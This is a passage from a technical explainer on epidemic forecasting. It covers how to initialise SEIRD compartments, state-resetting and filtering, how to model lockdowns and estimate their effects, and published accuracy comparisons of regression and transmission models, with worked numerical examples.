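The simplest method is to start with one infected person in a susceptible population and run the model to the present, as Korolev did for the United States and California. Similarly, *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (2025) sets I to the first reported count and sets E, recovered and D to zero. Starting this way needs almost no data, but it assumes that the model has described the epidemic correctly from the beginning.

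In the department, one exposed person would take about 300 days to produce today's 160 reported cases if beta were 0.15, and about 165 days if it were 0.2. A beta that fits the last fortnight rarely fits the whole outbreak, because people's behaviour has changed since the outbreak began. Chance also matters, since with an R0 of 1.5 a single infected person starts a lasting epidemic only about a third of the time.

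The forecaster can instead fit the starting values along with the rates. This uses the data, but it adds unknowns to a problem that already has too many. Korolev compared the two approaches on 500 simulated epidemics that began with two exposed people. Fixing the number at 16, eight times the true number, barely affected the estimate of R0, while fitting the starting values gave slightly larger errors overall. However, the estimated fatality rate halved whenever the assumed number of exposed people doubled. A fixed guess may therefore be good enough for forecasting next week's cases, but not the eventual number of deaths.

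Priors are ranges of likely values that the forecaster sets before looking at the data, often from clinical studies. *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026) describes a model with eight compartments. The data, on intensive-care beds, covered only one of them. The researchers took priors for the disease from the literature, simulated epidemics from them, and tightened them because some of the simulated epidemics were unrealistic. Where the data contain no information about a parameter, the result simply repeats the prior. Congdon (2021), in *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, warns that models relying on preset parameters may understate the uncertainty of their forecasts. But vague priors can also cause problems. In a growth-curve model of UK cases, Congdon's fitting procedure had trouble converging on an answer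 when the prior for the final size of the epidemic was too loose.

### Starting from recent cases

The forecaster can also fill the compartments from the case series, by moving each case back to the day the person was infected. *Simulation-based inference* does this with assumed times between stages, and counts everyone left over as susceptible. If people in the department's region are infectious for ten days, I contains everyone who became infectious in the last ten days. Seven days at 160 reported cases a day and three days at 130 add up to 1,510 cases. Dividing by a rho of 25% gives about 6,000 people. If rho is 12.5%, the estimate should be about 12,000.

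This method works worst for the newest infections, which matter most for the forecast. If publication takes four days, the latest reports describe people who became infectious four days ago. The forecaster has to extrapolate to estimate E and the newest part of I, and so assumes part of the trend that the model is meant to forecast.

A quicker fix is to adjust the forecast curve to match today's count without changing the compartments. Suppose the model gives 140 cases for today and 304 in four weeks, but today's actual count is 160. Adding the missing 20 raises the four-week forecast to 324, while multiplying by 160 ÷ 140 raises it to 347. Multiplying makes more sense if rho was wrong, because every later day will have the same percentage error. Both methods remove the visible jump, but they don't correct S, and they carry any backlog in the latest count into every later forecast.

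Zhao and colleagues left out the compartments and estimated only the recent R. They recommend a 7-day window where cases are plentiful and a 12-day window where they are few. The longer window gave steadier estimates for the seven counties around their university, which have about 229,000 people. When Harris County published a backlog of 14,129 cases on 21 September 2020, they replaced that day's figure with the average of the previous seven days and spread the excess over 31 days.

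This avoids most of the identifiability problem, because the forecast needs neither S nor rho. But R stays constant unless the forecaster changes it, and the method doesn't slow growth as people become immune. On 15 June 2020, while Texas was reopening, actual cases were between the forecasts with R unchanged and R 5% higher. In mid-October the seven counties' cases stayed near the bottom of the forecast range, although the recent trend had been upwards.

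*A Modified SIR Model for the COVID-19 Contagion in Italy* (Calafiore, Novara and Possieri, 2020) instead starts a forecast from every available day and takes a weighted average of the results. This reduces the effect of errors in any one day's data, although forecasts that start earlier have more time to accumulate error.

### State-resetting and filters

State-resetting replaces the model's calculated compartment sizes with new estimates from data before each forecast. One team in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub estimated I from deaths. It shifted daily deaths back in time, divided them by the fatality rate f to get daily infections, and added these up over the infectious period. For the department, two deaths a day and an f of 0.5% imply 400 infections a day some weeks ago. A week with 14 deaths could easily have had 10 or 18 by chance, which makes the estimate uncertain by about a quarter,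 and any uncertainty about f adds to this.

A Kalman filter partly resets the model each day, by an amount that depends on how much the forecaster trusts the model and the data. Suppose the model predicts 140 cases with a standard deviation of 20, and the reported count is 160 with a standard deviation of 10. The filter closes a share of the gap equal to the model's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 140 + 0.8 × 20 = 156. It also corrects the hidden compartments, in proportion to how closely each one moves with reported cases in the model.

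The filter's results depend on the starting uncertainty the forecaster gives it. If the standard deviation of the 140 were 2 instead of 20, the filter would close only 4% of the gap. In experiments in *Estimating Unobservable States in Stochastic Epidemic Models with Partial Information* (2025), a wrong starting value with no stated uncertainty took a long time to correct, while a wide starting range narrowed within days. A forecaster who does not know E or I should therefore set a large starting variance.

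A filter also cannot correct a compartment that hardly affects the data. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) models Italy's third Covid-19 wave, in which the number of recovered people had almost no effect on the observed series. The researchers set its starting value to the official count for 1 January 2021 (1,479,988), with an uncertainty of 2%, compared with 20% for most other compartments. The 2% looks optimistic because the official count misses some people who recovered at home and includes others whose immunity has since waned.

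Particle filters do the same job with many simulated epidemics, called particles. Each day the filter gives more weight to the particles that came closest to the actual count, then copies the heavily weighted ones and drops the others. If the count is 160, the reporting noise has a standard deviation of 38, and three particles predict 120, 160 and 200 cases, their weights are about 27%, 47% and 27%. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) uses 100,000 particles, and its exact starting method had little effect on the results after an initial period. This is reassuring for a model that tracks infections and R from a long series, but a new outbreak may not have enough data to cover that period.

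### How state-resetting models performed

The largest test of these choices used the death forecasts that teams sent to the US hub. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) collected 490,210 point forecasts from 61 models for 57 locations, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for 1 to 20 weeks ahead. Two of the researchers classified each model from its documentation, and their first classifications agreed 90% of the time. The researchers then compared the per-capita error of each model type with that of a constant forecast for the same place, date and horizon.

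The average error grew by 8% for each extra week ahead. One week ahead, the constant forecast did better on average than every type of model, according to the supplement, *Enhancing Epidemic Forecasting*. From two weeks on, compartmental models that reset their compartments did best. Those that didn't did worse than regressions, other non-mechanistic models and ensembles up to four or five weeks ahead, and better beyond that. Only 9% of the models reset their compartments, so the result comes from a few teams, which may have been more skilled in other ways.

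The most accurate long-range models also allowed people's behaviour to change. In one, R drifted towards 1 after a state reopened, and in another, restrictions returned once daily deaths passed 8 per million people.

Rahmandad and colleagues then built a model with only these features, called SEIRb. It has four compartments, and a weather factor adjusts transmission with the seasons. Beta falls as people perceive more risk:

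beta = beta0 × weather factor ÷ (1 + a × perceived death rate)^b

Here a and b are fitted for each state. When b is 1 and a times the perceived death rate is 1, beta is half its value with no perceived risk. The perceived death rate lags actual deaths, and the lag can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling. Just before each forecast, the researchers reset E and I once to match recent deaths and the trend in cases.

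SEIRb was tested on 46 dates and 53 states and territories, alongside versions with one feature removed. The full model beat the median of all the models, ranking in the top ten at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. Removing people's response to risk hurt accuracy most overall, making the model much worse than the median and worse than most individual models. Without resetting the starting values, the model was less accurate at short horizons, but the difference disappeared beyond eight weeks.

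The response to risk also helps explain why the constant forecast is hard to beat. People become careful as deaths rise, which lowers R, and relax as deaths fall, which raises it again. R therefore keeps returning towards 1, the value at which cases stay level.

The results only indirectly support state-resetting for the department's purposes. The study covered deaths, and Rahmandad and colleagues note that forecasting cases may need a more complex model because the share of infections found by tests varies. They also built SEIRb after the fact, using data from before Delta and before vaccination had changed the course of deaths. Waves in different states often coincided, so they provide less independent evidence.

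### Before and after the peak

Absil and colleagues avoided part of the problem of setting starting values by modelling hospital patients, whom Belgium counted every day. They assumed that patients were a constant but unknown share of infectious people. They took one starting value from the first day's count and gamma from the share of patients leaving hospital each day. They then had to fit only beta and a rescaled S.

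They fitted the model to successive two-week windows and forecast the next 60 days each time. They divided the average error by the average day-to-day change in the number of patients, so a score of 1 means the forecast was off by about a typical day's change. Forecasts from windows around the first peak scored about 1. Most others scored about 10, and some scored above 100.

The results are poor on the rise because early data determine only the product of beta and S. Absil and colleagues plotted the fitting error for every combination of the two and found a long, narrow valley of low error, in which the fitting routine sometimes stopped far from the best point. Around the peak, the slowdown shows how quickly the pool of susceptible people is shrinking, so beta and S can be estimated separately. After the peak, they become uncertain again, but this has little effect on the forecast because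 the decline depends mostly on gamma.

In most windows, a plain exponential curve forecast about as well as their model, which was clearly better only around the peak. When they found the peak with an automatic rule and ended the window two weeks after it, the score was 0.7 for Belgium, 14 for France and 8.5 for the median French department. The approach may therefore suit a department that has just passed a peak, though the forecasts would probably be less accurate than Belgium's.

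A close fit to past data is little evidence that a model will forecast well. The model closely fit the first four months of Belgium's epidemic, but an eighth-degree polynomial fit them even better, and its forecasts were very poor.

### Signs of a bad start

The most obvious sign of wrong starting values is a jump between the last observation and the first forecast. If the department's latest average is 160 and the model gives 120 for tomorrow, the forecast starts a quarter below that average. Before correcting the model, the forecaster should check whether the latest average includes a backlog. If it does, the model may be nearer the truth.

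An implausible total number of infections is easy to miss on a chart of daily cases. The run from one seed case, with beta at 0.15, implies that about 24,000 people in the region have ever been infected. If the department has recorded 20,000 cases, that total means tests found 83% of infections, but the model assumes they found 25%. In Korolev's fit for Japan, the estimated share of infections reported similarly reached its maximum of 100%, although other researchers had put the share in March 2020 at about 20–25%.

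A third sign is that the estimates change a lot when the forecaster refits the model a week later, even though cases have continued on the same trend. For example, if the estimate of R0 moves from 1.9 to 1.6 and the share of people already infected moves from 2% to 10%, the data are not determining either number. The forecasts for the next two weeks may still be usable, since both fits reproduce the recent growth, but the department should not publish the date or height of the peak.

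## Allowing for lockdowns and other interventions

A lockdown changes the growth rate that both kinds of model carry forward. The hand run of the SEIRD model, in which reported cases start at 160 a day and grow by 5.6% a day, illustrates the error this can cause. Suppose a lockdown on day 0 cuts beta from 0.2 to 0.06, and so R from 2 to 0.6. The table leaves out immunity, which would lower its largest figure by roughly 5%.

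| Day | New infections | Cases with no reporting delay | The same if growth had continued | Cases published after a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 246 | 160 | 160 | 109 |
| 3 | 271 | 114 | 188 | 129 |
| 7 | 261 | 86 | 235 | 160 |
| 10 | 243 | 75 | 276 | 114 |
| 14 | 218 | 65 | 344 | 86 |
| 21 | 177 | 52 | 504 | 65 |

The lockdown cuts new infections on day 0 from 820 to 246. They then rise slowly for four days because people who caught the virus earlier are still becoming infectious. After that they fall, eventually by about 3% a day. By day 14, cases with no reporting delay are at 65 a day, while extrapolation gives 344.

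With a week's delay, published cases keep rising until day 7. On day 8 the department publishes 140 cases, instead of the 169 that continued growth would have given. The seven-day average first falls on day 10. Real data would probably show the change later, because the SEIRD model assumes that a fifth of newly exposed people become infectious the next day. If everyone stayed exposed for exactly five days, published cases would first fall on day 12.

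A regression can respond only after that. With the earlier illustrative weights of 1.6 and −0.5 on the weekly averages, the department would forecast on day 7 an average of 172 cases a day for the following week, but the actual average would be 108. A week later it would forecast 105, and the actual average would be 73. Only the third forecast would be close, at 62 against an actual 57.

An SEIRD model with an unchanged beta does even worse in the first of those weeks, forecasting 200. It has an advantage only if the forecaster lowers beta on day 0, before any effect appears in the data, and that requires some idea of how far beta will fall.

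### Letting beta change in an SEIRD model

There are several ways to build interventions into the model. Each adds something to estimate and requires an assumption about the weeks ahead.

| Extension | New quantity to estimate | What to assume about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Step or gradual fall in beta | Size, date and duration of the fall | Beta stays at its new level |
| Change points found from data | Number of changes, and the date and size of each | No further change, or one of an assumed size |
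| Beta tied to mobility | How strongly beta responds to movement | How much people will move around |
| Beta as a random walk | How much beta varies from week to week | Beta stays near its latest value, with growing uncertainty |
| People reacting to deaths | Strength and delay of the reaction | People react as they did before |
| Compartments for hospital, quarantine or vaccination | Rates of admission, isolation or effective vaccination | Bed and tracing capacity, or the pace of vaccination |

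To model a gradual fall in transmission, the forecaster can lower beta by a fixed amount each day, for example by 0.02 a day for a week. The date of the fall matters more than its duration. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) simulated falls lasting 1, 7 and 14 days and got similar case numbers as long as the falls centred on the same date, but moving a strict intervention by five days changed the total number of cases more than threefold.

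A sudden fall in beta can also make an epidemic look as if it is ending when it isn't. If the lockdown cut beta only to 0.12, R would be 1.2 and the epidemic would still be growing. But daily cases, if reported without delay, would fall from 160 to 144 over five days before rising again.

The model can estimate the dates on which beta changes, called change points, and the size of each change. Dehning and colleagues fitted an SIR model with up to three change points to cases reported in Germany up to 21 April 2020, allowing for the delay between infection and report and for the weekly reporting pattern. Beta fell from 0.43 to 0.25 around 7 March, to 0.15 around 16 March and to 0.09 around 24 March. These dates match the cancellation of large events, the closure of schools and many shops, and a ban on most contacts. Since people stopped being infectious at a rate of 0.13 a day, R was still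 about 1.15 after the second change and fell below 1 only after the third.

Dehning and colleagues estimated the dates of the changes in beta from the case counts and from priors centred on the dates of the government's measures, with a standard deviation of only one day for the second and third. They also expected each measure to halve beta. Wider priors gave consistent results. The model with three changes fitted best, but it beat the model with two by less than one standard error.

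A change in behaviour took about two weeks to show up in the German case counts. To forecast during that gap, Dehning and colleagues suggest using the size of past changes as a prior for the latest one. On 25 March 2020, for example, a forecaster could have assumed that the new contact ban would reduce beta about as much as the earlier measures had.

Mobility data, usually from phones, can shorten the wait. A common formula is

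beta = beta0 × exp(−a × fall in movement)

With a beta0 of 0.2 and an a of 2, a 60% fall in movement gives a beta of 0.06. At longer horizons, the forecaster still has to forecast mobility. If infections take 12 days to appear in the counts, a four-week forecast depends on how much people move around over the next 16 days.

A team modelling almost 400 local areas in the UK tried mobility data and then dropped it. Mishra explains in *Reply to Discussion by authors of Mishra et al* that the data arrived late and caused large swings in the estimates that later case numbers did not always reflect. The team also left out indicators for government measures, since someone would have had to collect and check them for every area each day.

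Instead, the team modelled R as a weekly random walk, in which each week's value is the previous week's plus a random change. This avoids extending a trend in R, which Mishra says could have produced unrealistic values around turning points. But uncertainty about R grows quickly. If R typically changes by about 10% a week, a value of 1.2 today has an 80% range of 0.93 to 1.55 in four weeks, so the forecast has to allow for both decline and rapid growth. The random walk also does not account for a newly announced lockdown.

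Beta can also depend on the epidemic itself, as in the behavioural model of Rahmandad and colleagues. The forecaster then has to assume that people will keep reacting to deaths in the same way, which becomes doubtful once a vaccine arrives or people tire of being careful.

Some interventions work through the other terms of the equations. If contact tracers isolate a tenth of infectious people each day, people leave I at a rate of gamma + 0.1, and R falls from 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. The forecaster has to assume that tracers will keep up as cases rise. Vaccination removes people from S. In a region of a million, giving 10,000 people a day a vaccine that protects 80% of them would remove 112,000 people from S in two weeks and lower R by about 11%. A hospital compartment lets the forecaster fit the model to admissions and forecast the number of beds needed, though it may not affect transmission.

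A detailed model can still leave out important groups. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) describe a British model with about 700 variables, fitted to deaths, hospital occupancy and test results. Like the other models they criticise, it had no separate compartments for people at home under lockdown and key workers still going out. It also left out infections caught in hospital, although researchers studying Wuhan had already suspected in February 2020 that these made up 41% of cases there.

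### Adding interventions to a regression

A regression can include an indicator L, which is 1 during a lockdown and 0 otherwise:

next week's cases = 1.6 × this week − 0.5 × last week + v × L

Before the first lockdown, L is 0 in every row of the data, so v × L is 0 for any v. A v of −100 fits as well as a v of +100, and more weeks of pre-lockdown data would not help estimate v.

Data from regions that locked down earlier can be used to estimate v, but only if the effect is similar everywhere. In the worked example, cases in the first affected week were 64 below the regression's forecast. In a region with ten times as many cases, the same lockdown would have put them 640 below the forecast. A regression on the log of cases avoids this problem because v then represents a percentage change. The effect also builds up over several weeks, so the equation needs a separate weight for each week since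 the lockdown began.

Governments also choose when to act. The Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* discusses an official who compares a curve for places that closed their schools with one for places that kept them open. Closures would look harmful if places closed schools because cases were surging, and more effective than they were if places closed schools because their residents were already cautious.

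A forecaster can estimate the weight on mobility before any lockdown, because mobility already varies then. But a weight learned from ordinary weekends and holidays may be a poor guide to a 60% fall in movement. *How To Go Viral* (Ho, Lubik and Matthes, 2020) fitted US states with a model whose parameters depended on location data from 16 to 20 million mobile devices and on the share of tests that were positive. For Texas, plausible increases in social distancing or testing were associated with up to 50% fewer cases. For New York, where cases had peaked early and sharply, neither made much difference. Its forecasts of new cases, made in May and June 2020, were mostly accurate, but they missed the sharp rise at the end of June and caught up only by mid-July.

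A regression fitted to a short window of recent data eventually drops the data from before the lockdown, but this takes longer than the length of the window. In the worked example, published cases reflect the lockdown from day 8. If the equation forecasts next week's average from the averages of the last two weeks, each example spans three weeks, so the first example that fully reflects the lockdown is complete on day 28. A 21-day window contains only such examples from day 48.

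A faster remedy is to correct each forecast by the latest error. Hendry, Castle and Doornik (2020), in *Why short-term forecasts can be better than models*, call such an abrupt change a structural break. They compare it to a traveller from Boston to California who decides to go to Canada instead, while the forecaster keeps predicting progress towards California. Their method fits many trend lines, selects and averages the useful ones, and adjusts the forecast using the gap between earlier forecasts and outcomes.

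In the worked example, the regression's forecast of 172 was 64 too high. Subtracting that whole error from its next forecast, 105, gives 41. The actual figure is 73, so the corrected forecast is 32 too low, while the uncorrected one is 32 too high. Subtracting half the error gives 73, the actual figure. A week later, however, subtracting half the regression's latest error gives 46, which is further from the actual 57 than the uncorrected forecast of 62. By then the regression already reflects most of the change, so the correction counts it twice. The forecaster therefore has to decide how much to correct and when to stop.

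The method of Hendry and colleagues did well in the first weeks of the European lockdowns. Up to 4 April 2020, their one-week forecasts of deaths in a group of mainly European countries had a mean absolute error of 629, compared with 1,068 for Imperial College London's forecasts. With the following week's data included, the errors were 678 and 1,912. After 11 April the two were about equally accurate. The method's developers made this comparison themselves, and it covers only a few weeks, but the lockdowns were beginning to affect deaths in those weeks, which is when a quick correction is most useful.

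### The Lucas critique

Corrections repair a forecast after a break, but they do not help an official who wants to know what a new policy would do. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, was about economic models but applies just as well to epidemics.

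In the two-lag equation derived from the SEIRD model, the weights on the last two days' cases are 1.7 and −0.68 when beta is 0.2, and 1.7 and −0.708 when beta is 0.06. That difference of 0.028 turns growth of 5.6% a day into an eventual decline of 3% a day. Nobody could have estimated the second pair of weights from data collected before the lockdown.

An SEIRD model is less exposed to the critique because sigma and gamma mainly describe the illness, and a lockdown does not change how long the virus takes to make someone infectious. Only beta needs a new value, but the critique still applies to beta because it partly describes behaviour. If the first lockdown cut beta by 70%, a third one might cut it by less, because many people already work from home or have grown tired of the rules. Tying beta to a policy indicator does not solve this, because the estimated effect of the policy still comes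 from past behaviour. *Epidemia* (2021) describes a software package with this limitation, which runs a regression inside a transmission model to estimate the effects of control measures.

### Estimating what the lockdowns did

To choose a new value for beta, a forecaster needs evidence from past interventions. The best-known estimate is in Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020, because testing differed too much between countries to compare case counts. In their renewal model, each country had its own starting R, which could change only when the government introduced one of five measures: advice on self-isolation, social distancing, school closures, a ban on public events, or a lockdown. They assumed that each measure cut R by the same percentage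 in every country, except that the last one in each country could have a somewhat different effect.

Flaxman et al. (2020) estimated that R fell from about 3.8 on average to 0.66, and that lockdown alone cut it by 81% (range 75% to 87%). They also estimated that 3.1 million deaths were averted, by comparing their model with an illustrative version in which R never fell. This comparison overstates the deaths averted because people would have become more careful even without government action, although overwhelmed hospitals would have increased deaths if R had stayed high.

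One objection is that nobody can separate the effects of measures introduced within days of each other. Suppose a school closure and a lockdown together cut R by 80%. Cuts of 20% and 75% would do this (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), and so would cuts of 50% and 60%. If the measures start a few days apart, infections between the two dates give some information about the first measure's effect, but death data blur it because people infected on the same day die over several weeks. Flaxman and colleagues accepted this for the milder measures and said only the effect of lockdown was identifiable.

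Their critics doubt even that. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Simon Wood (2021) notes that the model favoured a few large changes in R over several small ones and allowed only lockdown's effect to vary between countries, which made the effects of earlier measures hard to detect. Sweden had no lockdown, so the model treated its last measure as one and could attribute to a milder measure there the effect it attributed to lockdown elsewhere.

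Flaxman and colleagues found that the estimated effect of lockdown stayed large in every country when they let it differ freely between countries. Their estimates of R also agreed with estimates from other data. For France, they estimated 0.68, and a study of hospital records found 0.67. This agreement supports their estimate of R in early May but does not show which measure lowered it.

Later studies have dealt with the overlap in different ways. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* repeated its analysis with one country left out at a time. The results mostly held, but those for school closures and bans on gatherings depended heavily on Australia, Sweden and Switzerland. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimated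 the combined effect of each set of measures instead of the effect of each measure. The combined estimate is enough for a forecaster who expects the same set of measures again.

### Whether behaviour changed first

A second objection is that people had become careful before the lockdowns. Wood reconstructed the daily number of fatal infections in the UK from deaths and the time between infection and death, assuming only that infections changed smoothly. Fatal infections appeared to be falling, with R below 1, before the lockdown of 24 March 2020. In Sweden they began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK. When Wood replaced the step changes in R in Flaxman and colleagues' model with a smooth curve, it gave the same result for the UK.

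The steps matter because a lockdown divides the population. Suppose that on the first day 80% of infections are among people who stay at home, with an R of 0.4, and 20% are among key workers, with an R of 0.9, so the average R is 0.5. After three rounds of infection, most infections are among key workers and the average is 0.77, although neither group has changed its behaviour. A model that holds R constant after lockdown can't reproduce this rise in R, so it may distort the earlier part of the curve to fit the data on deaths.

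Wood's smooth curve has the opposite weakness. In a test with simulated infections that doubled every three days and then dropped by 80% overnight, the method put the peak two or three days before lockdown instead of one. An error of a day or two would not explain a decline that was already substantial by lockdown. A survey in England asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and Wood and colleagues report that infections reconstructed from the answers also peaked before lockdown. People's memories of dates are unreliable, but they do not depend on the assumptions of the death-based models.

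Wood and colleagues extended the analysis to ten European countries. Infections began to fall at the time of a lockdown in only two cases, the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one. Wood and colleagues do not conclude that lockdowns had no effect. Waves in Sweden and Switzerland were broader when those countries stayed open, which fits with lockdowns making infections fall faster.

The researchers disagreed about Germany mainly because they used different dates. Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany*, estimated when each reported case had been infected, starting from the date of first symptoms, and then fitted a regression with change points. Infections grew by 32% a day until 5 March and by about 10% a day until 10 March, then fell by about 2% a day until 27 March and by 6% a day after that. They began to fall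 before schools closed and almost two weeks before the contact ban, which Dehning and colleagues had found necessary to stop the growth.

Dehning and colleagues' first analysis used only the dates of reports, so it could not allow for changes over time in the delay between symptoms and reports. Küchenhoff and colleagues had to fill in 28% of the symptom dates themselves, but their data are better suited to the question. They also report a reply from Dehning's team, who refitted their model to better data. The team argued that infections can fall for a while as beta declines even though R is still above 1, as in the example where beta drops to 0.12. This is possible, since the later measures could have prolonged such a dip. However, according to Küchenhoff and colleagues, the new fit showed R falling earlier than the first analysis had.

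How much of the fall in beta to expect from a lockdown depends on whether people have already become careful. Suppose R fell from 3.8 to 1.2 because people became careful, then to 0.7 after lockdown. The total fall is 82%, but the lockdown itself reduced R by only 42%. Applying the 82% to a population that is already careful would make the forecast far too optimistic.

Comparisons between countries try to measure this extra effect. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) compared Sweden with a weighted mix of countries that had locked down. They estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have cut Swedish infections by about 75% and deaths by about 38%, even though Swedes had already reduced their movements substantially. The effects would have started only after three to four weeks. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for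 Sweden* used similar comparisons and found a reduction in deaths of about 40% by mid-May. By contrast, *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) quotes a study that compared eight other countries with Sweden and South Korea and found no clear extra benefit from mandatory stay-at-home orders and business closures. The estimates for Sweden depend on what would have happened there under a lockdown, which data from other countries can only approximate.

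### Answering a what-if question

A forecaster who assumes how a lockdown affects transmission can use a transmission model to project cases under one, something a regression without data on lockdowns cannot do. The table below shows the results for the department's epidemic, with 160 published cases a day and a beta of 0.15, if a lockdown starts today. It assumes a week's reporting delay and ignores immunity.

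| Assumed fall in beta | R | Cases a day in one week | In two weeks | In four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 197 | 243 | 369 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 197 | 176 | 182 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 197 | 135 | 101 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 197 | 96 | 47 |

The one-week forecast is the same in every row because everyone it counts became infectious before the lockdown, so the department can use it without settling the argument about lockdowns. By four weeks, the forecast under a 30% fall is nearly four times that under a 70% fall, and the difference comes entirely from the assumed size of the fall. The SEIRD model calculates how transmission unfolds over time, but the size of the lockdown's effect has to come from studies like those above.

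Projections of this kind have sometimes been badly wrong. In 2020 a team at Imperial College projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the whole population practised social distancing short of a full lockdown. According to Wood and colleagues, this was the scenario closest to what Sweden did, but fewer than 6,000 people died. In December 2021, modellers at two British universities projected how many hospital beds the Omicron variant would fill in England without a lockdown. The government declined to impose one, and occupancy stayed well below the scenarios featured in the official advice. Only a scenario in which Omicron was a tenth as severe as Delta had a range that included the outcome. The error in the Omicron projections came largely from the assumed severity, which more detail about contacts would not have corrected.

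Other people can also overlook the assumptions when they use the results. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state cited Flaxman and colleagues' article in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. Such estimates rely on an illustrative scenario in which R never falls and nobody becomes more careful.

The department can reduce this risk by publishing all four rows, each with its assumed fall in beta, and then dropping rows as data arrive. By day 14 the published count should be near 96, 135, 176 or 243. These are far enough apart to rule out at least some of the assumptions, unless testing has changed.

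## Which model forecast better in published comparisons

One or two weeks ahead, neither regressions nor transmission models have consistently forecast better, and models of the same kind have often differed more from each other than the two kinds differ on average. Some researchers compared both kinds on past or simulated epidemics, using the same data and rules for every model. Others scored the forecasts that teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub each week. Teams made these forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, but they chose when to take part and how carefully to build their models.

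### Hospital patients in simulated and real outbreaks

Béchade and colleagues tested 14 models on 324 simulated epidemics and then on the first year of Covid-19 in five countries. They generated the epidemics with Covasim, which simulates individual people, using a population of one million with Swedish ages and contact patterns. They halved, kept or doubled each of four features of the disease, such as the chance that an infected person develops symptoms, which gave 81 diseases. They ran each disease with four patterns of movement: constant, seasonal, interrupted by sudden lockdowns, and copied from Swedish data.

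Every 20 days, each model was fitted to data from the epidemic up to that point and used to forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days later. Dates with fewer than ten patients, 44% of the total, were left out because they would have favoured whichever model did best when few people were in hospital. That left 2,549 forecast dates.

Four of the models were regressions on past values, and seven were versions of the SIR or SEIR model, most of them with an extra compartment for hospital patients (SIRH). Two others fitted an exponential curve against time. The baseline repeated the average of the last seven days. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of eight of the models, after dropping each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

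| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat average | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| Exponential curve | 17% | 39% | 22% | 49% |
| Linear regression on 20 daily lags | 76% | 545% | 21% | 90% |
| Penalised regression on the same lags | 47% | 312% | 16% | 51% |
| ARIMA | 32% | 135% | 22% | 48% |
| Vector autoregression | 31% | 110% | 22% | 44% |
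| SIRH, eight-day illness assumed | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| SEIR with mobility | 21% | 41% | 21% | 44% |

In the simulations, the exponential curve had the smallest errors. All four regressions did worse than the flat average at 14 days, while six of the seven transmission models had errors between 41% and 78%. The simulator was also a transmission model, which may have given the transmission models an advantage.

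The real data came from Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States. At 7 days, 10 of the 13 other models beat the flat average. At 14 days, the only one to beat it was the SIRH model that assumed an eight-day illness and estimated the length of hospital stays. The median of all 14 forecasts was more accurate than any single model, with errors of 14% at 7 days and 27% at 14 days.

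The gap between the SIRH model's 31% error and the linear regression's 90% is a poor guide to which type of model forecasts better, because it compares the best transmission model with the worst regression. Five of the seven transmission models had 14-day errors of 48% or more, and the typical error of the four regressions was about 50%. The simulation results would not have led anyone to choose this SIRH model, because it had the largest errors there of the four basic SIRH versions. The SEIR model with mobility did best in the simulations, but on the real data its 14-day errors were larger than the flat average's.

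The flat average's 14-day error was 100% in the simulations and 38% on the real data, so hospital numbers changed much faster in the simulated epidemics. Some of the difference may be because people become more careful as an epidemic grows. The test on real data was also small. It made one forecast every 20 days in 2020 for five countries, which gives at most about 90 forecasts, many of them from the same spring and autumn waves.

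The department cannot apply these errors directly to its own forecasts, because Béchade and colleagues forecast the number of patients in hospital, which changes more slowly than daily cases and is less affected by changes in testing. Their models also used complete data, without reporting delays.

### New cases in six US states

Banholzer and colleagues forecast reported cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. Every Sunday for 51 weeks from March 2020, they fitted five models to the previous 56 days of data and forecast the following two weeks. Two of the models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, use the renewal equation. The other three are statistical. SARIMA is an autoregressive model of changes from the same day a week earlier. Prophet fits a trend made of connected straight lines. A Gaussian process predicts each day's value from the others, giving more weight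 to days close in time.

The comparison used the continuous ranked probability score on the logarithm of cases, which evaluates the whole forecast distribution much as the weighted interval score (WIS) does. The Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, scored best in all six states, and Prophet scored worst. SARIMA, a plain autoregressive model, scored about the same as the renewal models EpiEstim and EpiNow2, and all three did somewhat worse than the Gaussian process. Two weeks ahead, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant.

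EpiEstim, SARIMA and Prophet gave forecast intervals that were too narrow. The intervals from the Gaussian process and EpiNow2 covered the outcomes about as often as they should, but EpiNow2's two-week intervals were by far the widest.

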